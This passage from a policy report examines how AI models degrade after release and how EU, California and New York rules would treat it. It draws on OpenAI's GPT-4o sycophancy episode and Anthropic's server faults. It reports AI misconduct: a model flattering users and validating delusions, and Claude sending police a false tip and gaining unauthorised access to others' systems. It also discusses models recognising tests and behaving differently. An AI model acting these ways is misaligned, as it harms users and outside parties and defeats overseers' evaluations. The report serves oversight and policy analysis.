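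To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided they could skip the final formal vote on delayed standards if the earlier round of comments and voting went well. They would deal with the comments in the next version, so the first could contain faults that reviewers had already pointed out. Even so, a flawed standard may be more useful to a small firm than none. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission for more openness in how these organisations work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request matters because the standards will largely decide what "appropriate" means, and most of the people the systems score have no seat on the committees.

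### Was the delay justified?

The main argument for the delay is that the standards weren't ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and member states were slow to set up their authorities, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from the European Parliament's research service. Without standards, each provider would have had to work out what the Act required, and might have had to redo the work when the standards appeared. A firm with ten employees probably can't afford to pay lawyers twice for this work, as a large software company can.

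The other concern was duplication with medical device law, which already requires a maker of X-ray software to manage risks, monitor its device and report incidents. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where such laws protect people at least as well as the AI Act, so that some of the Act's requirements for regulated products can be limited. The Act already limits incident reports for medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights. These limits are reasonable if the two laws are equivalent, because reporting the same fault twice does not make patients safer.

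However, much of the Act does not depend on standards. A firm can count how many qualified applicants its hiring tool shortlists, publish the figure and check it again a year later without any European standard. The EU could have postponed only the harder requirements. Instead, the Omnibus gave providers of Annex III systems another 16 months before they must declare how accurate their systems are, and hiring tools will continue to score applicants during that time.

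The delay also leaves more systems outside the Act even after the duties begin. Under Article 111, the Act generally does not apply to high-risk systems sold before that date until their design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply regardless. This gives providers of exempt systems a reason to avoid major updates, even when a system is getting worse because conditions have changed. If the recruitment firm had sold its tool in November 2027 and never redesigned it, it could have left the new certificate out indefinitely without breaching the Act.

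## General-purpose AI models that changed after release

The recruitment tool had one task, so its provider could state how many qualified applicants it should shortlist. A general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, may draft contracts, repair software and give advice on divorce. The EU's high-risk duties apply to particular products and uses, and US guidance on bank models excludes generative AI. The most detailed public accounts of how general-purpose models get worse after release come from the companies that run them.

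### An update that made GPT-4o too agreeable

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning excessively agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat (2025) reported that users also found it supporting delusions.

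| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | OpenAI releases the update to all ChatGPT users |
| 27 April | After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving and changes its standing instructions late that night |
| 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| 29 April | OpenAI publishes a first explanation |
| 2 May | OpenAI publishes a detailed account |

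OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

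Changing how much each signal counts can change which answer scores higher. In an invented example, a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.4 and 0.9. The frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.50 if the main signal counts for 80% of the total, but the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.62 if that share falls to 40%. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, as Waymo's new prediction method may have before it made cars drive past school buses.

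The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, which cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality. It also did well in an A/B test, in which the company compares the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of other users. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

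Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the good figures, and it released the update because users in the A/B test liked it. It now says this was the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, and the same kind of rating had probably helped cause the fault. People tend to rate a flattering model highly, so testing with more users would only have made OpenAI more confident. A regulator should ask whether a provider's release test uses any measure that the provider also used in training.

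OpenAI promised six changes. It would treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds to block a release, add a test phase for volunteers, give more weight to expert testers, improve its automated tests and A/B tests, better evaluate whether models follow its published principles, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It was also adding sycophancy tests to its release process. An outsider can verify the promise about announcements by comparing release notes with changes in the model, but verifying that expert testers carry more weight requires access to OpenAI's internal decisions.

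### Three faults in the servers that ran Claude

In the GPT-4o case, the model itself changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how faults in the infrastructure that ran its Claude models made their answers worse in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Dates | Cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | From 5 August; Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September | Software sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 |
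| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September | A misconfigured speed improvement made unsuitable words likely | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code |
| Lost words | From 25 or 26 August; Anthropic reversed the change on 4 September for one model and on 12 September for another | A shortcut for finding the likeliest next word sometimes returned completely wrong results | Worse answers from Claude Haiku 3.5, and probably from some other models |

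The third fault had existed for months. In December 2024, engineers found that the system sometimes dropped the most likely word, so they added a workaround. They removed it the following August because they thought they had fixed the cause, which exposed a deeper fault that the workaround had been hiding. This fault could appear or disappear depending on something as irrelevant as whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools.

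At first, about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased this share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Some had many, because after one request went to the wrong server, the same user's later requests were likely to go there too.

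The sample-size formula from the chest X-ray section shows why a general test could miss this decline. Suppose Claude completes 80% of test tasks on the right servers and 50% on the wrong ones (both figures are invented). The tester again accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching the decline.

| Where the tester runs the tasks | Success rate falls from 80% to | Tasks needed |
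|---|---|---|
| On all servers, with 0.8% of tasks misrouted | 79.76% | About 172,000 |
| On all servers, with 16% misrouted | 75.2% | About 450 |
| Only on the wrong servers | 50% | About 13 |

Anthropic therefore needed to run its tests on the servers its customers were using and separate the results by server type, but it did not necessarily need larger tests. It has since promised to run quality tests continuously on those servers, and a regulator could ask whether it breaks down the results this way.

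Anthropic gives further reasons for the delay. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so its final answer may still pass a test. The test results were noisy, and the faults caused different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules also limited when engineers could read customers' conversations, particularly those that customers had not submitted as feedback.

Users noticed the faults before tests detected them. Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback, and it started to investigate only late in the month. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company told customers on 12 September that it had found the causes. It published a postmortem on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began.

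### Incidents that stay in the logs for months

Some incidents prompt no complaints because no user is dissatisfied. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took actions on real websites that it should not have taken, such as submitting a sensitive form. The company concluded that the cases had minimal real-world impact, but it was slow to discover at least one of them.

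On 18 July 2026, a Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip. Anthropic told the police on 7 October (*Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, CBS News, 2026), 81 days after the tip was sent. At most 19 of those days came after the discovery, so a strict deadline for reporting known incidents would have shortened only the smaller part of the delay.

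A deliberate search can miss an incident. In July 2026 Anthropic examined about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the search overlooked a set of transcripts. When staff examined those in August, they found a fourth case, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other cases of similar severity.

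A regulator could ask each provider how soon it reviews its logs and which logs it leaves out. With the provider's agreement, the regulator could also plant a mock incident in the logs and time how long the provider takes to find it.

### Products that change when their supplier does

If a clinic uses a general-purpose model to turn doctors' notes into letters for patients, the letters can get worse when the supplier retrains the model or moves it to other servers. The same can happen to a medical device built on another company's foundation model. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle.

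Some suppliers let customers keep using a fixed version of a model. This protects the clinic from a retrained model, but it would not have helped with the Claude faults, because the servers changed while the version stayed the same. The clinic's choice of platform mattered more. Misrouting peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests overall but at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service, and it affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests on Google's.

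The clinic's software company could keep 200 old notes, have the model write the letters again every night, and check how many are acceptable. The same note can produce a different letter each time, so the result will vary even when nothing is wrong. If 95% of letters are normally acceptable, the nightly figure will fall to 92% or lower by chance about once every three weeks. The company should therefore repeat the test after one bad night and call the supplier after several in a row.

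Such a test works because the clinic has one task. The model's supplier has no equivalent list of 200 notes because it does not know every task its customers have. Those tasks also change. OpenAI was surprised by how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less a year earlier. Flattery that does little harm in a birthday poem can do a great deal of harm when someone asks whether to stop taking medication.

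### Do tests predict behaviour in use?

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that AI models can test well and still behave badly in use, but it does not show how often this happens. Rao and colleagues list sycophancy, invented facts and security exploits among the problems that people have reported after release, and note that even the most rigorous testing does not always predict performance. Published accounts are a skewed sample, because companies rarely write about updates that performed as the tests predicted. To estimate how well tests predict behaviour, a regulator would need test results and later outcomes for every update.

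A further difficulty is that models may recognise when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) asked models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. These results show that models can recognise many tests, but they don't establish whether models behave differently when they do.

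If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the error in the results can be large. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 1% of real conversations, recognises 80% of tests, and never gives dangerous advice in a test it recognises. The measured rate would be 0.2 × 1% = 0.2%, a fifth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind would make this estimate more precise but no closer to 1%. The provider could score a random sample of real conversations in the same way and compare the two rates, but it would need users' consent or a method that protects their privacy.

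An AI model can also mistake a real environment for a test. In Anthropic's four cybersecurity cases, the test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds before release, as is normal in such tests. A regulator could not infer from these cases how often the released product would do the same.

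### The EU code of practice

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk", roughly the risk that the most advanced models cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice that describes one way to comply, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure these models.

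The Act's duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The GPT-4o update came before the duties began, and the first Claude fault began three days after.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a provider to monitor its model after release for information about systemic risks. Suggested methods include user feedback, rewards for people who find faults, and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. The provider must also give independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. If the risks are no longer acceptable, the provider must restrict,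 withdraw or recall the model as necessary, but it sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

Before release, the provider gives the EU's AI Office a report that justifies accepting the model's risks and names foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. This resembles a safety case that names the measurement that would disprove it. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the code, sets out when the provider must revise the report, such as when the model's tendencies have changed materially. If a deliberate change to the model makes the revision necessary, the provider must finish it before releasing the change.

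The provider must also report serious incidents after it becomes aware that its model was involved.

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to someone's physical or mental health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

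The provider must report harm if there is a reasonable suspicion that the model caused it, and must keep its records for at least five years. However, the law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the code does not settle the criteria for reporting serious incidents.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, as Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* reports. These developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also result from certain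 causes, such as help with making biological weapons or loss of control over the model.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat to life, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries caused by loss of control, tampering with the model or theft of it. It also covers a model that deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The California Legislature requires each report to state whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. This requirement is sensible because Anthropic found some of Claude's unintended actions in its own internal use of the model.

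According to CalMatters (2025), the public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, and the versions lawmakers receive may omit trade secrets. The state will publish a summary starting in 2027. A company whose product depends on a faulty model is therefore unlikely to learn about the fault from California in time to act.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it close to California's law. It will take effect on 1 January 2027. The main difference for incidents is that developers will have 72 hours to report them, instead of the 15 days California allows.

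### Would either episode have required a report?

Suppose all three sets of rules had applied in full to both models in 2025.

| Rules | GPT-4o update | Claude faults |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Incident report only if OpenAI knew or had good reason to suspect serious harm to someone | No |
| SB 53 | No | No |
| RAISE Act | No | No |

The GPT-4o case comes closest to a reportable incident under the EU code, which counts serious harm to mental health. If OpenAI had learned that a user had suffered a breakdown after the model encouraged a delusion, it would have had 15 days to report it. OpenAI's account mentions concerns about mental health but no such case. Chat logs rarely show what happens to a user afterwards, so serious harm could have occurred without OpenAI knowing.

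The duty to revise the risk report might have applied too, since the update was deliberate and changed the model's tendencies. But the duty applies only if a change materially undermines the justification for considering systemic risks acceptable. OpenAI expected a subtle change and had good test results, so before the release it would probably have concluded that no revision was necessary. It restored the old version within days of the release.

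None of the rules would have covered the Claude faults. The models became less capable, which does not obviously increase the risk of a catastrophe, and Anthropic reported no deaths, injuries or other serious harm. Even if 16% of requests had gone to the wrong servers for a year, and the clinic's letters had been worse all that time, nobody would have had to tell a regulator.

This is a reasonable outcome for laws that target catastrophes. An AI Office with a few dozen specialists should not spend its time on faults like stray Thai characters. But the public then depends on companies to disclose when a general-purpose model becomes less reliable in ordinary ways. OpenAI and Anthropic both published unusually detailed accounts of such faults, and a provider that doesn't disclose similar ones may look more reliable than either.

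A regulator could fill much of the gap with reporting rules that do not require proof of harm. For example, a provider might have to send a short notice whenever it withdraws an update because of the model's behaviour, or whenever a fault degrades more than 1% of requests for over a day. The first rule would have covered GPT-4o. The second would not have applied to the Claude misrouting while it affected 0.8% of requests, only after it grew at the end of August, so a threshold based on the share of users affected might work better.

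Such a rule could punish companies for withdrawing bad updates, so a provider might leave a faulty version in place and repair it quietly to avoid the notice. The rule would therefore have to cover significant repairs as well as withdrawals. A notice should also not count as an admission of fault, a principle the EU code already applies to its incident reports. Providers make many small repairs, so the threshold would need to be high enough to keep the number of notices manageable.

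The notice should also go to the businesses that use the model, with the affected dates and versions. The clinic could then find the letters it sent on those days and have a doctor reread them.
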